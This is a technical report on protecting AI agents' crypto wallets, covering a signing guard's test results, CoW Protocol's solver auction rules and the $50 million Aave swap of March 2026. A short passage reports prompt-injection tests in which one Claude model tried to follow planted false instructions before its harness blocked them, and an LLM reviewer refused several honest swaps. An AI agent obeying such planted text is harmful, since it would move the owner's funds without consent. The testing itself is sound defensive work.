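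The median decision took 0.163 seconds, and the slowest of 499 took 0.51 seconds. Simulation took up most of that time, while the constraint checker took only milliseconds. The blockchain software ran on the same machine, so a wallet that has to query a remote server would wait longer.

### A language model as reviewer

Many developers propose that a second language model review an agent's transactions. The Proof-Gated Signing paper tested this with a Claude model from Anthropic on 120 of the scenarios, half of them harmful. The reviewer saw 242 transactions in shuffled batches with neutral labels and was told to judge each one separately. In one version of the test, it also saw the simulation's result.

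The reviewer prevented 58.3% of the harmful scenarios both with and without the simulation. Proof-Gated Signing prevented 93.3% of the same set. The simulation did change the reviewer's decisions, but the changes cancelled out:

| Scenario (five of each) | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with simulation | Proof-Gated Signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: a fake pool returns far too little | 1 stopped | 5 stopped | 5 stopped |
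| Harmful: a pool's code changes after the check | 3 stopped | 0 stopped | 5 stopped |
| Harmful: sandwich attack on a swap with no minimum | 5 stopped | 4 stopped | 5 stopped |
| Harmful: a fake bridge keeps the deposit | 0 stopped | 0 stopped | 5 stopped |
| Honest: swap with no minimum, no attacker | 0 passed | 4 passed | 5 passed |
| Honest: large swap with high price impact | 1 passed | 5 passed | 3 passed |

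A bridge is a service that moves tokens from one blockchain to another.

The simulation helped with the fake pool because it showed how little the wallet would get back. It also raised the share of honest scenarios that the reviewer approved from 85% to 98%. But it was misleading when a pool's code changed after the check, because it had run before the change and showed no problem. The reviewer approved all five of these cases with the simulation, compared with two without it.

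The developer considers this the test's main lesson for anyone overseeing agents, but it rests on only ten decisions. If the simulation made no difference and the decisions were independent, all three refusals would still fall among those made without it about one time in twelve by chance. The explanation is still convincing, because the reviewer's evidence was accurate but described a state that no longer existed when the transaction ran.

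Without a simulation, the reviewer flagged every large swap that had no minimum output, which the guard doesn't check for. It did so before anything had gone wrong, as a careful human reviewer would. But it also refused all five honest swaps of that kind, which Proof-Gated Signing could safely allow because it adds its own minimum. The two methods could work together, with the reviewer checking whether a trade makes sense and the contract enforcing the limits. The owner then shouldn't let a clean simulation override the reviewer's objections.

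The developer also let two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku, operate the wallet. Each attempted ten tasks, six of which contained text meant to redirect the agent. Both models ignored a false invoice and a fake pool. Haiku reported that it had tried to follow two of the other false instructions, but the software running it blocked the attempts before they reached the guard. Both models proposed depositing money in a fake bridge that looked legitimate except that the wallet would get nothing back, and the guard refused. The models knew they were working on a test blockchain, so they may have behaved differently than they would with real money.

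### Small losses inside the policy

The wallet still lost money in nine of the 140 harmful scenarios, all from one family in which the agent kept making swaps that each lost about 1.8%, which the policy allows. In the family's tenth variant, the guard refused the first swap because it would have lost too much. In the other nine, only the session budget could stop the losses, and it capped them at between $4,530 and $4,760 per scenario. With no guard, they ranged from $5,700 to $10,800.

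The attacker could start again in the next session with a full budget, so the owner also needs a longer-term limit, as with a daily loss budget.

The dollar allowance creates a similar gap for tiny transactions. With s at 3% and f at $25, a transaction worth up to about $25 can lose everything and still satisfy the value policy, so a hundred of them could lose $2,500. A smaller f would close most of this gap, but it would also reject some small legitimate trades with high fixed costs.

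### Honest trades that fail

The guard refused three of the 120 honest scenarios. All three were swaps of about $100,000 to $117,000 in the smaller of the test's pools, and they cost between 2.2% and 2.6%. Those costs were below the 3% limit but would have exceeded it if the oracle's prices had been off by the full width of the band. Similar swaps that cost between 1.1% and 1.9% passed. In the worked example, the full 1% tolerance allows a cost of only about 1.1%, so the guard presumably tightens the tolerance on more expensive swaps. Those swaps would then be the first to fail if the market moved.

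Testing transactions one at a time makes the guard look slightly more convenient than it would be in use. The developer also ran five sessions of 40 random honest transactions each, and 183 of the 200 passed. Four failures were unrelated to the guard, because the agent had tried to withdraw more than it held. The guard blocked four large swaps, and its session budget stopped the other nine transactions, in three of the five sessions, after between 23 and 31 transactions. Ordinary fees and price impact count as losses, so an honest agent that trades often will eventually use up a fixed budget. The developer suggests scaling the budget with the amount traded, or counting only costs above the expected level against it. The second option would need a cap on expected costs, for the same reason that Firdani's draft standard needs one.

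In those sessions, a simulated arbitrageur returned the pools to the oracle's prices after every transaction. Without it, the agent's own trades moved pool prices away from the oracle's, and only 155 of the 200 transactions passed. In a real market, arbitrageurs would usually close this gap, but a similar one could still open if the oracle stopped updating or prices moved faster than it could follow.

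### Unknown tokens and wrong prices

The guard rejects transactions involving tokens it doesn't track because it has no price for them. This is safe, but it rules out many of the obscure tokens that agents trade. The policy also rejects legitimate bridge transfers, because money leaves the wallet and nothing arrives on the same blockchain. The owner has to approve a bridge in advance to use it, and the protection then depends on how well the owner chose which bridges to approve.

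The proof relies on true prices lying inside the band. If the oracle reported $2,500 when ETH was worth $2,000, the guard would still approve the example swap. The wallet could pay 50,000 USDC for WETH worth about $39,200, a loss of 21.6%, and every post-condition would hold. The proof doesn't verify the source of the prices, so all the earlier requirements for an independent reference still apply.

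A wider band makes the guard less dependent on the oracle but can stop all trading. Some Chainlink feeds update only when the market has moved by 2%. With a 2% band on both tokens, the same policy would require at least 20.18 WETH for 50,000 USDC. This is more than the market price, so every honest swap of that size would fail. To trade with such a feed, the owner would have to raise s well above 3% and so accept larger losses on every trade.

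The agent must also have no other way to sign, so the developer proposes a wallet contract that accepts only transactions that have passed through the guard. The owner would still have to control signed messages separately, because some let another party move tokens later without a transaction from the wallet.

### One author for the guard and the tests

The same person designed the guard, wrote the policy and invented the attacks. The 93.6% figure describes this collection of attacks, and the developer warns against treating it as a real-world rate. It would have been lower with a second family of small repeated losses and higher with another family of obvious thefts.

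The published uncertainty range, 88.2% to 96.6%, is also too narrow. It was calculated as if the 140 scenarios were independent, but the ten variants in a family nearly always ended the same way. Counting each family once gives 13 successes out of 14, with a range of roughly 69% to 99%.

The test market was simpler than a real one. Its pools spread their tokens evenly over all prices, its oracle never moved, and nearly all its attackers followed a script. The developer didn't replay any past thefts. A second run of all 1,300 combinations of scenario and defence gave identical results, so the software behaves consistently, but this doesn't show that it would work elsewhere.

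Before publication, an independent audit recalculated the results and compared the code with the proof. It found a mistake in how the guard credited payments, and that the headline claim wrongly attributed every failure of the simulation-only defence to state drift. None of the original drift attacks had adapted to the guard's limits. The developer corrected the code and added the scenarios with the short-changed payee and the trader who reads the limits. The developer next plans to replay past thefts on a copy of the real blockchain and test the guard against attacks written by people who haven't seen it.

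## How solver auctions accept or reject candidate trades

In a solver auction, several firms compete to execute an order, so a user who signs an order with a carelessly low minimum output may still get a good price. That protection depends on which firms bid. This section focuses on CoW Protocol because it is the largest, with about $11.2 billion of trades on Ethereum in September 2025, compared with $1.8 billion for 1inch Fusion and $650 million for UniswapX.

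CoW DAO's *CoW Protocol Documentation* groups the exchange's rules by how they are enforced. The smart contract enforces some, and software that runs outside the blockchain enforces others. The rest are governance rules, which CoW DAO has voted for and can punish solvers for breaking.

| Stage | Who enforces it | What it compares the trade with |
|---|---|---|
| Quote | Off-chain software | Other solvers' quotes and a simulation |
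| Placing the order | Off-chain software | The owner's balance, and a quote that affects fees |
| Validity of a bid | Off-chain software | The order's limit and other orders in the same bid |
| Fairness filter and choice of winner | Off-chain software | Other bids |
| Settlement | Smart contract | The order's limit |
| Check on the settled trade | Off-chain software | The winning bid |
| Later review of the price | Governance | A list of on-chain pools |

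### The quote

An agent selling 500,000 USDC for ETH first requests a quote from CoW's order book, the service that accepts orders. The order book passes the request to some of the solvers, and each one replies as if it were bidding in an auction with a single order and practically no minimum. The order book returns a "fast" quote once two solvers have replied, and an "optimal" quote once every connected solver has replied or run out of time. CoW DAO's developer page *Enumeration* lists a third setting, "verified", which chooses only among quotes that passed a simulation. According to the page, orders are supposed to start from verified or optimal quotes.

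The simulation stops a solver from winning with a quote it can't deliver, but a quote of 9.5 ETH for 500,000 USDC also passes if a real pool pays that amount. According to CoW DAO's *Solver rewards*, a single verified quote removes all unverified quotes from the ranking. If one solver quotes 199 ETH and its simulation fails for a technical reason, a verified quote of 9.5 ETH wins. Something similar happened in the $50 million swap of March 2026.

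Preferring verified quotes makes sense because anyone can promise 250 ETH in an unverified quote. But a verified quote at one-twentieth of the unverified ones is a warning that something is wrong, and the software could stop instead of picking a winner.

CoW also pays solvers for accurate quotes, out of a budget of about 10% of its revenue. It measures accuracy against the price at which the order later executes:

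error = |quoted rate − executed rate| / executed rate.

The five closest quotes share the reward in proportion to 1/error². If only two solvers quote, with errors of 0.1% and 0.2%, they get 80% and 20%. A solver that quotes 9.5 ETH earns almost nothing if competition raises the executed amount to 199 ETH, because its error is 95%. But if the order also executes at 9.5 ETH, the error is zero and the solver earns the full reward. The reward therefore encourages solvers to predict the executed amount, even if that amount is far from the market price.

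Trading Strategy's software library documentation, *eth defi.cow.quote*, includes a sample reply from CoW with a field that shows whether the quote is verified. An agent's software can read this field, but it still has to do its own comparison of the quoted amount with a reference price.

### From the quote to a signed minimum

The quoted amount already allows for network costs and CoW's own fee. The trader's software subtracts any fee for the app that placed the order, then applies the slippage tolerance to the remainder. If the example pool, which pays 166.7 ETH for 500,000 USDC, is the only market, a 0.5% tolerance gives a signed minimum of 165.8 ETH. CoW's own fee, 0.02% in the documentation's sample reply, barely changes that minimum.

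The amount before fees still includes the trade's price impact, because the software calculates it by adding fees back to the quote. The documentation calls this amount the "spot price" and describes it as a theoretical perfect-world price, which is misleading for large trades. In the example, CoW's "spot price" is 3,000 USDC per ETH, although the pool's price is 2,500. A developer who used that field as the reference price would miss the whole 16.7% loss.

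CoW's main code sample shows the user the minimum they would receive and asks whether to proceed. A second sample, for developers who want more control, fetches a quote and signs it without asking for confirmation. An agent's developer should put the value check between fetching the quote and signing it.

Before accepting the signed order, the order book checks the order's signature and format, and whether the owner has enough tokens and has given permission to move them. It also compares the order with the existing quote, or a new one, to classify it for purposes such as fees. This comparison does not check whether the trade is good value. An order counts as a market order if it demands a price no better than the quote, so an offer of 500,000 USDC for at least 1 ETH qualifies.

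### Entering the auction

Each blockchain has its own autopilot, a program that collects the orders and runs the auctions. It leaves out orders that have expired, that the owner can't pay for, or that involve tokens CoW doesn't support or the autopilot can't price.

The autopilot gets these prices from selected solvers, from services such as 1inch and Paraswap that search many exchanges, and from pools such as Uniswap's. It gives them in the blockchain's own currency, which on Ethereum is ETH. So CoW already has most of what it needs to calculate the value ratio described in the section on price bounds. If one USDC is worth 0.0004 ETH, the agent is giving up 200 ETH worth of USDC, and an order that accepts as little as 9.4 ETH could lose more than 95% of that value.

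The documentation describes using the prices to score bids and to convert fees, rewards and penalties into one currency, but it doesn't describe any rule that rejects an order because its limit is too low. A check based on these prices wouldn't be fully independent, since some come from solvers that may bid on the order, but it would still be much better than no check when the shortfall is 95%.

An owner whose wallet is a smart contract can check trades against an outside price without CoW's help. The autopilot and the settlement contract both test whether the wallet's signature is valid, and Milkman uses that test to run a price checker.

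### Bids and scores

Solvers have a few seconds to reply. Each can submit several bids, and a bid can cover one order or many. A solver may trade through pools, use its own tokens, or match two users who want to trade in opposite directions.

CoW DAO's *What is solving?* gives the scoring formulas. Take an order to sell an amount y, with a limit price π stated as units sold per unit bought. If a bid would give the user x, then

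surplus = x − y/π

and

score = (surplus + CoW's fee) × price of the token bought.

The term y/π is the minimum output, so surplus is the amount the user receives above it. With a minimum of 165.8 ETH, a bid of 199 ETH has a surplus of 33.2 ETH. With a carelessly low minimum of 9.4 ETH, the same bid has a surplus of 189.6 ETH, although the user receives the same amount. A high score may therefore come from a good bid or from a minimum that was set too low.

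A valid bid must have a positive score and respect each order's limit. On the careless order, a bid of 9.5 ETH passes both tests, and it wins if nobody else bids.

All orders in a bid that trade the same tokens in the same direction must also get the same price, except orders that cost more to run because they trigger extra actions. This stops a solver from favouring one user over another within a bid, but the solver could still give both users the same bad price.

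Within the auction itself, the autopilot's prices affect only the score. If the autopilot values ETH at twice its true price, the score of every bid on the example order doubles and the ranking stays the same. The error can change the result when the auction adds up scores from orders for different tokens. Governance forbids solvers from inflating a score with fake tokens or trades with themselves, which they might otherwise be tempted to do if a worthless token had a high recorded price.

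### The fairness filter

A solver that handles several orders together can save on network fees or match users with each other, but it may not share the benefit fairly. Suppose order A sells USDC for ETH and order B sells COW for DAI. Solvers submit separate bids for each order, and two of them submit joint bids:

| Bids | Score on A | Score on B | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best separate bids | 100 | 100 | 200 | Standard for comparison |
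| First joint bid | 130 | 90 | 220 | Rejected |
| Second joint bid | 105 | 108 | 213 | Wins |

The autopilot first finds the best separate bid for each pair of tokens in each direction. It then rejects any joint bid that scores lower than the best separate bid on any pair. The first joint bid would leave B's owner worse off than a separate trade, so the autopilot rejects it even though it has the highest total score. From the bids that remain, the autopilot picks the combination with the highest total score. All orders for the same pair in the same direction must go to the same winning bid, but several solvers can win parts of one auction.

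In the earlier auction, described in an old version of CoW DAO's *Solver competition rules*, the solver with the highest score won the whole batch, so the bid of 220 would have won. The governance proposal for the change, on Goverland, lists this uneven sharing as one of the problems to solve. CoW began moving to the new auction in the summer of 2025.

The best separate bids are only the best that solvers submitted, though CoW DAO describes them as representing the best possible execution against outside liquidity. If the only separate bid for B had scored 5, a joint bid scoring 130 and 6 would have passed the filter and won with a total of 136, even if a solver that did not bid could have scored 100 on B.

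CoW DAO acknowledges edge cases in which a solver gains by bidding less than it could, because its lower bid makes the filter easier for its opponents to pass.

### Why a lone solver may bid low

CoW pays winning solvers roughly what they add to the auction:

reward = total score of all winners − total score without this solver − score of its wins that it didn't settle.

If the separate bids in the example came from other solvers, the auction would have scored 200 without the second joint bid. The solver who made that bid raises the score by 13 and earns a reward worth 13. Bidding low wouldn't increase the solver's income, because it would only turn part of the reward into trading profit, and the solver might lose the auction. In theory, solvers should bid the best price they can offer.

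However, CoW caps the reward, which on Ethereum can be at most half the fee CoW earns on the trades. A 0.02% fee on 500,000 USDC is $100, so the reward is at most $50. Suppose one solver can get 199 ETH for the order and the next best can get 190. The first solver earns $50 if it bids 199, but if it bids 190.1 and still gets 199 from the market, it keeps 8.9 ETH, or about $22,000. CoW DAO acknowledges that a solver far ahead of its rivals can gain by underbidding.

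The incentive to offer a good price is therefore weakest in auctions with little competition, where the user most needs it. CoW tries to attract more bidders with a second type of reward. Until 30 June 2026, this reward depended on how many executed orders a solver had bid on. Now, for each ordinary market order that executes, the solvers that bid on it share one point in proportion to the surplus they offered. A lone bidder gets the whole point even with a poor bid, but a second solver that offers the same surplus takes half. CoW multiplies each solver's points by the share of its wins that it settled on time, then uses the results to divide up the money. This gives solvers a reason to look for neglected orders, though it can't help if no solver knows a good route for the token.

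### Settlement

On Ethereum, the winning solver has three blocks, or about 36 seconds, to execute the trade. The settlement contract checks that the solver is on an approved list, that the owner signed the order, and that the traded amounts comply with the signed quantity and limit.

The contract enforces only the signed minimum price, not the winning bid. If a solver wins with 199 ETH and then pays 166, the contract accepts the trade because 166 is above the minimum of 165.8. CoW's off-chain rules require the solver to pay what it bid, and CoW can remove it from the auction at once, pending a manual inspection. The threat of removal strongly deters a firm that wants to keep trading, but removal comes after the user has received 33 ETH too little.

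An honest winning solver bears any slippage between its bid and the trade. If pool prices move and the solver can get only 198.5 ETH, the user still receives 199 ETH. The settlement contract holds a reserve that can cover the missing 0.5 ETH, and CoW charges the solver for the shortfall in the weekly accounts.

The solver can also decide not to trade. For two tokens whose prices don't move together, the penalty for this on Ethereum is capped at 0.01% of the order's value or $20, whichever is lower. On a 500,000 USDC order, 0.01% would be $50, so the $20 limit applies. If ETH rises by 0.1% before settlement, buying the promised ETH costs the solver about $500 more, so the solver may prefer to pay the penalty. If it does, the user loses time but keeps the tokens, and the order can enter another auction if it hasn't expired. CoW DAO says it chose the penalties so that solvers will usually settle,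 given how far prices tend to move in the time available. Skipping trades also lowers a solver's share of the weekly rewards.

### The EBBO test

CoW's closest equivalent to an outside price check happens after the trade. Under its standard, Ethereum's best bid and offer (EBBO), an order should get at least as much as it would from the best route through a specified list of on-chain exchanges. The standard is named after a US rule that protects small investors by making brokers look for the best price across stock exchanges.

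*Towards formalizing EBBO rules*, a post on CoW's forum, gives an example. A user wants to sell 100 WETH for COW, and there are three constant-product pools:

- 100 WETH and 1,000,000 COW,
- 100 WETH and 1,000 GNO, and
- 1,000 GNO and 1,000,000 COW.

GNO is another token, which a solver can use as a stepping stone. Leaving out fees, the routes pay:

| Route | COW received |
|---|---|
| Everything through the first pool | 500,000 |
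| Everything through GNO | 333,000 |
| Two-thirds through the first pool, one-third through GNO | 600,000 |

Trading all 100 WETH in the first pool returns 1,000,000 × 100 / 200, or 500,000 COW. On the second route, 100 WETH buys 500 GNO, which buys about 333,000 COW. Splitting the order between the two routes returns 600,000 COW, because each part moves the prices in its pools less. Ordinary routing software can find this split, so *Towards formalizing EBBO rules* argues that every solver should match it. Under that rule, a solver that paid only 500,000 COW would owe the user another 100,000.

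But both routes start at a price of 10,000 COW per WETH. At that price, 100 WETH is worth 1,000,000 COW, so the best split, which returns 600,000 COW, still loses 40%. Under EBBO, that result is fair because no listed route pays more. A value check with a 3% bound would require at least 970,000 COW and stop the trade. EBBO can show that a solver routed an order well, but not that the order was too big for the market.

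The EBBO check also depends on which exchanges are on its list. On Ethereum, the list contains Uniswap v2 and v3, SushiSwap, Swapr, Balancer v2 and PancakeSwap, with eight common tokens as possible intermediate steps in a trade. On the Linea and Plasma blockchains, it contains only Uniswap v3. Centralised exchanges don't count. If a token trades mainly on an exchange that isn't listed, a solver can satisfy EBBO with a price well below the one available there.

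### Why EBBO is hard to enforce

The forum post reports that large changes in the pools between the start of an auction and a solver's bid were the most common cause of false alarms. It proposes finding a violation only if the standard route would have paid more at every block from the order's creation to its settlement. One participant complained that solvers would be liable for price changes they couldn't control, but only for unfavorable ones. Another replied that the proposed rule already prevents this, because a solver that matched the best route at the start of the auction would not be found in violation.

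The rule is lenient toward solvers, though. If the best route pays 600,000 COW in every block of the period except one, when it pays 490,000, a solver that pays 500,000 throughout still complies.

Under CoW's current procedure, the core team picks a block between the start of the auction and settlement, works out the best listed route at that block, and compares it with what the user received. The solver has 72 hours to propose a different block. The team may then recalculate the shortfall at that block, and the solver can't challenge the new result.

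Computing time is another obstacle. One participant suggested calculating EBBO before each auction and giving it to solvers as a higher minimum, so that bids would have to meet it during the auction instead of being reviewed later. The authors answered that an auction contained more than 2,000 orders and that finding the best route for all of them would take too long. Solvers had about two seconds to quote a single order. Checking only the orders in submitted bids would be faster, but the authors thought even this might be difficult.

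The authors wanted the standard to be an open-source program that anyone could run, but someone would have to update it regularly for new exchanges, network fees and tokens that require extra steps to trade. A participant called mvcorreia asked why CoW didn't use its best quoting solver instead, arguing that a program worse than that solver would be a poor standard, and a better one would make the quote competition unnecessary. The authors agreed that strong quoters should beat the program, but said that some of them had still broken EBBO, which the auction at the time sometimes rewarded.

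Another participant's main objection was that solvers should propose every trade they can find, and that if CoW cares about EBBO, the auction should use it to choose the winner. It is unreasonable to expect solvers to hold back bids that the scoring system would reward, especially when most trades earn them less than 0.001 ETH. The argument is convincing, and the fairness filter now partly addresses it by comparing each joint bid with separate bids before the auction chooses a winner. Because the filter only compares bids with each other, it can't replace EBBO when there is only one bidder.

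Even perfect software may be unable to meet the standard for every order when orders compete for the same liquidity. In the example, a user selling 100 WETH alone could get 600,000 COW. If two users each sell 100 WETH through the same pools, they get about 857,000 COW in total, or 429,000 each, so no solver using only those pools could meet the standard for both.

The forum post *Combinatorial Auctions* and the proposal for the new auction both say that EBBO isn't a long-term solution. The post criticises how much work EBBO takes and the central role it gives to the people who carry it out. CoW has kept EBBO alongside the fairness filter.

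### Refunds and penalties

If the review finds a shortfall, the solver has 72 hours to refund the user. If it doesn't pay, CoW bars it from the auction and the core team publishes the calculation on the forum. Three days later the case goes to a vote. If the vote passes, CoW takes the refund from the solver's bond, which is money deposited as security. If the vote fails, the solver can return to the auction. CoW considers only violations reported within three months, so the owner of an agent that trades often may find bad prices too late to report them if they wait for the annual accounts to look.

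A full bond is $500,000 in dollar-tracking tokens plus 1.5 million COW, and it can cover more than one solver. Some solvers start with a smaller bond of $50,000 and 500,000 COW, within a larger pool that CoW DAO manages. The smaller bond should cover the 100,000 COW in the forum example, but it would cover only a small part of a $50 million trade.

A refund also requires that the solver broke a rule. If the user signed a low limit, only one solver bid, and no listed route paid more, the user can lose almost everything even though every stage of CoW's process worked as designed.

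### Auctions with a falling price

UniswapX and 1inch Fusion also let users sign orders for others to execute, but their usual auctions start with a high output that falls until somebody accepts. On UniswapX, the signed order contains a starting output, an ending output and a period over which one turns into the other:

required output = start − (start − end) × time elapsed / length of auction.

Suppose an agent offers 500,000 USDC for 200 ETH, and the amount of ETH it requires falls steadily to 198 over 60 seconds. After 30 seconds, a solver has to deliver 199 ETH. A solver that can buy 199.2 ETH on the market with the 500,000 USDC breaks even after 24 seconds. It can wait longer to make a profit, but a competitor may fill the order first.

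UniswapX's contract checks the signature, the deadline and whether the required output arrives. Some orders initially give one solver the exclusive right to trade, usually after a private round of quotes. In newer versions, a service that Uniswap runs can adjust the amounts after the user signs, but the contract allows only changes that favour the user.

1inch Fusion starts from the minimum and adds a percentage that shrinks to zero:

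required output = minimum × (1 + remaining increase).

The auction starts at 199.98 ETH if the minimum is 198 ETH and the initial increase is 1%. The increase can fall quickly at first and slowly later, following a schedule in the signed order. The contract checks the signature, the amount due at that moment, and whether the solver may fill the order yet. 1inch's software normally suggests the schedule and the minimum based on a quote.

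Neither exchange's contracts compare the floor with an outside market price. The user signs the floor, but the user's software usually chooses it. If that software works from a bad quote, the falling price offers less protection than CoW's auction would. Suppose an order is worth about 200 ETH at the market price of $2,500, but the software sets a starting output of 170 ETH and a floor of 165. The first solver to respond can deliver 170 ETH and keep nearly 30. Other solvers would accept a smaller profit, but they can't offer the user 199 ETH because the output only moves down from 170. They can only compete by responding faster or paying more to get their transaction into the block first. On CoW, solvers competing for an order with the same floor can bid the output up to 199 ETH.

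Setting the starting output too high does less harm. It delays the trade until the price has fallen far enough, and the market may move meanwhile.

These quotes are also hard to verify from outside. Matcha Meta, a service from the company 0x that compares prices across exchanges, leaves out CoW Swap, 1inch Fusion and UniswapX because it lists only services that provide full trading instructions with their quotes. It needs those instructions to simulate the trades.

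### Using the limit as a value check

On all three exchanges, the agent's owner can supply the missing comparison by setting the floor from an independent reference price before signing. With the 3% bound from the earlier example, the floor is 194 ETH, and no solver can fill the order for less, regardless of the quote or how few solvers bid.

A strict floor costs little on CoW because users don't pay for orders that expire, whereas each failed attempt on an ordinary pool costs a network fee. If the best quote is 166.6 ETH, a floor of 194 ETH turns the agent's request into an out-of-market limit order. Solvers earn no points towards the weekly rewards for such orders, so some may ignore it. The order will then probably expire, and the agent should treat that as a refusal. If its software instead fetches a new quote and lowers the floor to match, it would undo the check.

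## The $50 million swap of March 2026 and the limits of warnings

On 12 March 2026 a person using a phone swapped tokens worth $50.4 million for tokens worth about $36,000. Although the trader was not an AI agent, the case matters for agents because software handled nearly every step, and it shows how automated checks behave when the price is off by a factor of more than a thousand.

The tokens were deposit receipts from the lending service Aave. One aEthUSDT is a claim on one USDT deposited there, and aEthAAVE is the equivalent for AAVE, Aave's own token. The owner wanted to turn a dollar deposit into an AAVE deposit in one step. Aave's website passed the order to CoW Protocol.

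Ehsan1579 (2026), in *50 million USDT exchanged for 35,000 USD AAVE*, traced the transaction and read the code behind it. Combining that trace with CoW's account of the quotes gives the following figures, with AAVE at about $110:

| | AAVE for 50.43 million USDT | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Market price, with no price impact | 458,500 | $50.4 million |
| Minimum under a 3% price bound | 444,700 | $48.9 million |
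| Best quotes from solvers | 45,000 to 55,000 | $5–6 million |
| The quote that passed verification | 329 | $36,200 |
| Minimum the user signed | 324.95 | $35,700 |
| Amount received | 327.24 | $36,000 |

### Three quotes, all of them terrible

Three solvers sent quotes. The software that CoW uses to verify quotes had a fixed ceiling of 12 million units of gas, set when trades needed less computation. The better quotes failed verification because their routes were too complicated to stay under that ceiling. The only quote that passed, from a firm that CoW calls Solver A, offered about 329 AAVE.

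Live Bitcoin News' *CoW Protocol Breaks Down $50M Aave v3 Trade Disaster* (2026) reports that the best route needed about 20 million units of gas, more than Ethereum has allowed in a single transaction since its Fusaka upgrade. That route would have failed even without CoW's ceiling, so the ceiling can't be blamed for the whole disaster. The other rejected quote may have been usable.

CoW then checked whether the surviving quote was reasonable. According to Ehsan1579, its code required only a positive gas cost and an output above zero.

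An independent value check would have prevented the user's loss by rejecting all three quotes. Even the best quote, $6 million for $50.4 million, has a value ratio of 0.12, far outside any bound discussed so far. Repairing the ceiling might only have reduced the loss to about $45 million.

### The signed minimum

Aave's website suggested a slippage tolerance of 1.21%, based on the tokens' volatility and the size of the order. Applied to the surviving quote, it gives

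329 × (1 − 0.0121) = 325.0 AAVE,

almost exactly the minimum that the user signed.

Grabina, an engineer at Aave, put the quote at under 140 AAVE (Grabina, 2026), and several news reports repeated the number. That can't be the quote behind this order, because the order's minimum was 325 AAVE, and a minimum is the quote less a slippage tolerance. He was right that slippage wasn't the problem. He also took the fact that the user received 0.7% more than the minimum as confirmation that the swap had worked as intended.

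A signing service with an outside price would have compared the trade's 324.95 AAVE with the 444,700 required by the 3% bound and refused to sign. Even if its price for AAVE had been $110,000, a thousand times too high, the bound would still have required about 445 AAVE, so the service would still have refused.

### The solver that won and didn't deliver

Once the order was in the auction, another firm, Solver E, found a much better route and won twice in a row. Neither trade reached the blockchain. CoW found no failed transactions and concluded that Solver E had never submitted the trades, although a transaction sent through a private channel can also disappear without a trace. CoW was still investigating when it published its post-mortem. If Solver E's route also needed more gas than Ethereum allows, that would explain why neither trade appeared, but nobody has established that it did.

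Solver E then stopped bidding. Solver B, whose bids had worsened with each auction, won the third by default. CoW conceded that its auction "has no mechanism to detect or escalate this pattern", The Block reports.

A value check at this stage would probably have rejected Solver E's bids too, since CoW says that even the best quotes meant a loss of about 90%. A cruder test could have caught the final bid without any outside price, by pausing the trade for investigation when the only remaining bidder offered far less than the winner of the previous auction. That test works only if a better bid happens to have appeared first.

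### A pool with 17.65 WETH

Solver B's route redeemed the deposit for USDT, bought 17,957.8 WETH on Uniswap, and sent all of it to a SushiSwap pool that held 17.65 WETH and 331.63 AAVE. The pool's total holdings were worth about $73,000. Leaving out fees, the constant-product formula gives

331.63 × 17,957.8 / (17.65 + 17,957.8) = 331.3 AAVE,

which is what the pool paid. A buyer willing to accept a 3% price impact could have spent about $1,100 there.

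The first leg, from USDT to WETH, looks overpriced, though Ehsan1579 and Rekt's *Price Impact Kills* (2026) both describe it as normally priced. The order paid 2,808 USDT per WETH. If AAVE cost $110, the ratio of the reserves in the SushiSwap pool puts ETH at about $2,060, and the first leg lost about $13 million, or 27%. Some of Rekt's dollar conversions imply an ETH price nearer $2,300, which would still mean a loss of 18%. Rekt also reports that a bot made $2.6 million by trading after this leg, which was possible only if the order had moved the price. A 3% check on the first leg alone would therefore have stopped the transaction before it reached the tiny pool.

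CoW's settlement contract accepted the trade because 327.24 AAVE exceeded the signed minimum of 324.95. A Milkman price checker would have withheld the signature at this point.

### Two post-mortems

Aave and CoW published their accounts on 14 March. Aave blamed an illiquid market. BeInCrypto's *Aave Targets Swap Safety With New Feature After $50 Million Incident* reports that the quote was already 99.9% below the expected value and that the user confirmed it. CoW described a series of failures, several of them its own: the old gas ceiling, the solver that didn't deliver, and a possible leak of the pending transaction. CoW's report is the more self-critical of the two, as yyctrader notes in *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss*.

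Aave's explanation covers more of the loss, though. About $45 million would have been lost even with the best quote, because the order was enormous, had to execute all at once and couldn't be partly filled. CoW's failures account for at most the remaining $5–6 million. But either company's software could have prevented the entire loss by blocking the trade, and neither did.

Aave's software correctly calculated the loss. The website displayed "High price impact (99.9%)" and required the user to tick a box accepting a possible loss of 100%. Aave says an internal log shows that the box was ticked on a mobile device. This was a value check of sorts, but ticking a box was enough to override it.

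Sources disagree about whether the user saw the right numbers. Ehsan1579 found that the website requested its quote without some of the data that the real order would carry, so the two might not match. Another article by Ehsan, listed in Flashbots' *The MEV Letter*, argues that Aave showed an optimistic quote and then posted a materially different order. If so, the user agreed to a different trade from the one that took place. The 99.9% in Aave's account fits the quote of 329 AAVE but not one worth $5 million, which supports Aave's version. However, that figure comes from Aave's own records, because the blockchain doesn't store what appeared on the phone.

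The suspected leak didn't cause the user's loss, because no earlier transaction in that block had used the SushiSwap pool. Solver B had sent the transaction through a private channel, but the website Etherscan gave it a label that normally appears only when a transaction has been visible in the public queue. CoW thinks the leak helped other traders profit within the same block.

### Who got the money

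In the next transaction, which is recorded in full on the blockchain, a bot sold AAVE into the drained pool and extracted about 17,930 WETH. By the constant-product formula, about $14,000 worth of AAVE would have been enough. The bot paid 13,088 ETH to the block builder, the firm that assembled the block, and 4,824 ETH went to the bot's own address.

The dollar figures in the press are less certain. Rekt values the bot's gain on the AAVE leg at $9.9 million in one place and $11.1 million in another; using two different ETH prices for the same 4,824 ETH would roughly account for the difference. The widely quoted $34 million for the builder, Titan, is an estimate of what it took in from several transactions, including about $1.2 million that it passed on to the validator. The bot traded in the AAVE pool only after the user did, so its trade there was not the sandwich attack that some reports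 described, and the user would have received the same 327 AAVE without the bot.

The size of Aave's fee is also uncertain. The company first said it had collected about $600,000, then revised the figure to $110,368, and offered to return the money once the user proved their identity. Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with Ehsan1579's trace, which shows that all the USDT went on to Uniswap and only about 4 AAVE, worth roughly $450, stayed in CoW's contract.

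### What changed afterwards

CoW removed the gas ceiling within days, promised to refund its fees, and said it was discussing with Aave whether very large orders should have a mandatory cooling-off period. CoW reported only the removal as already in place, and that change does nothing about quotes that are valid but terrible.

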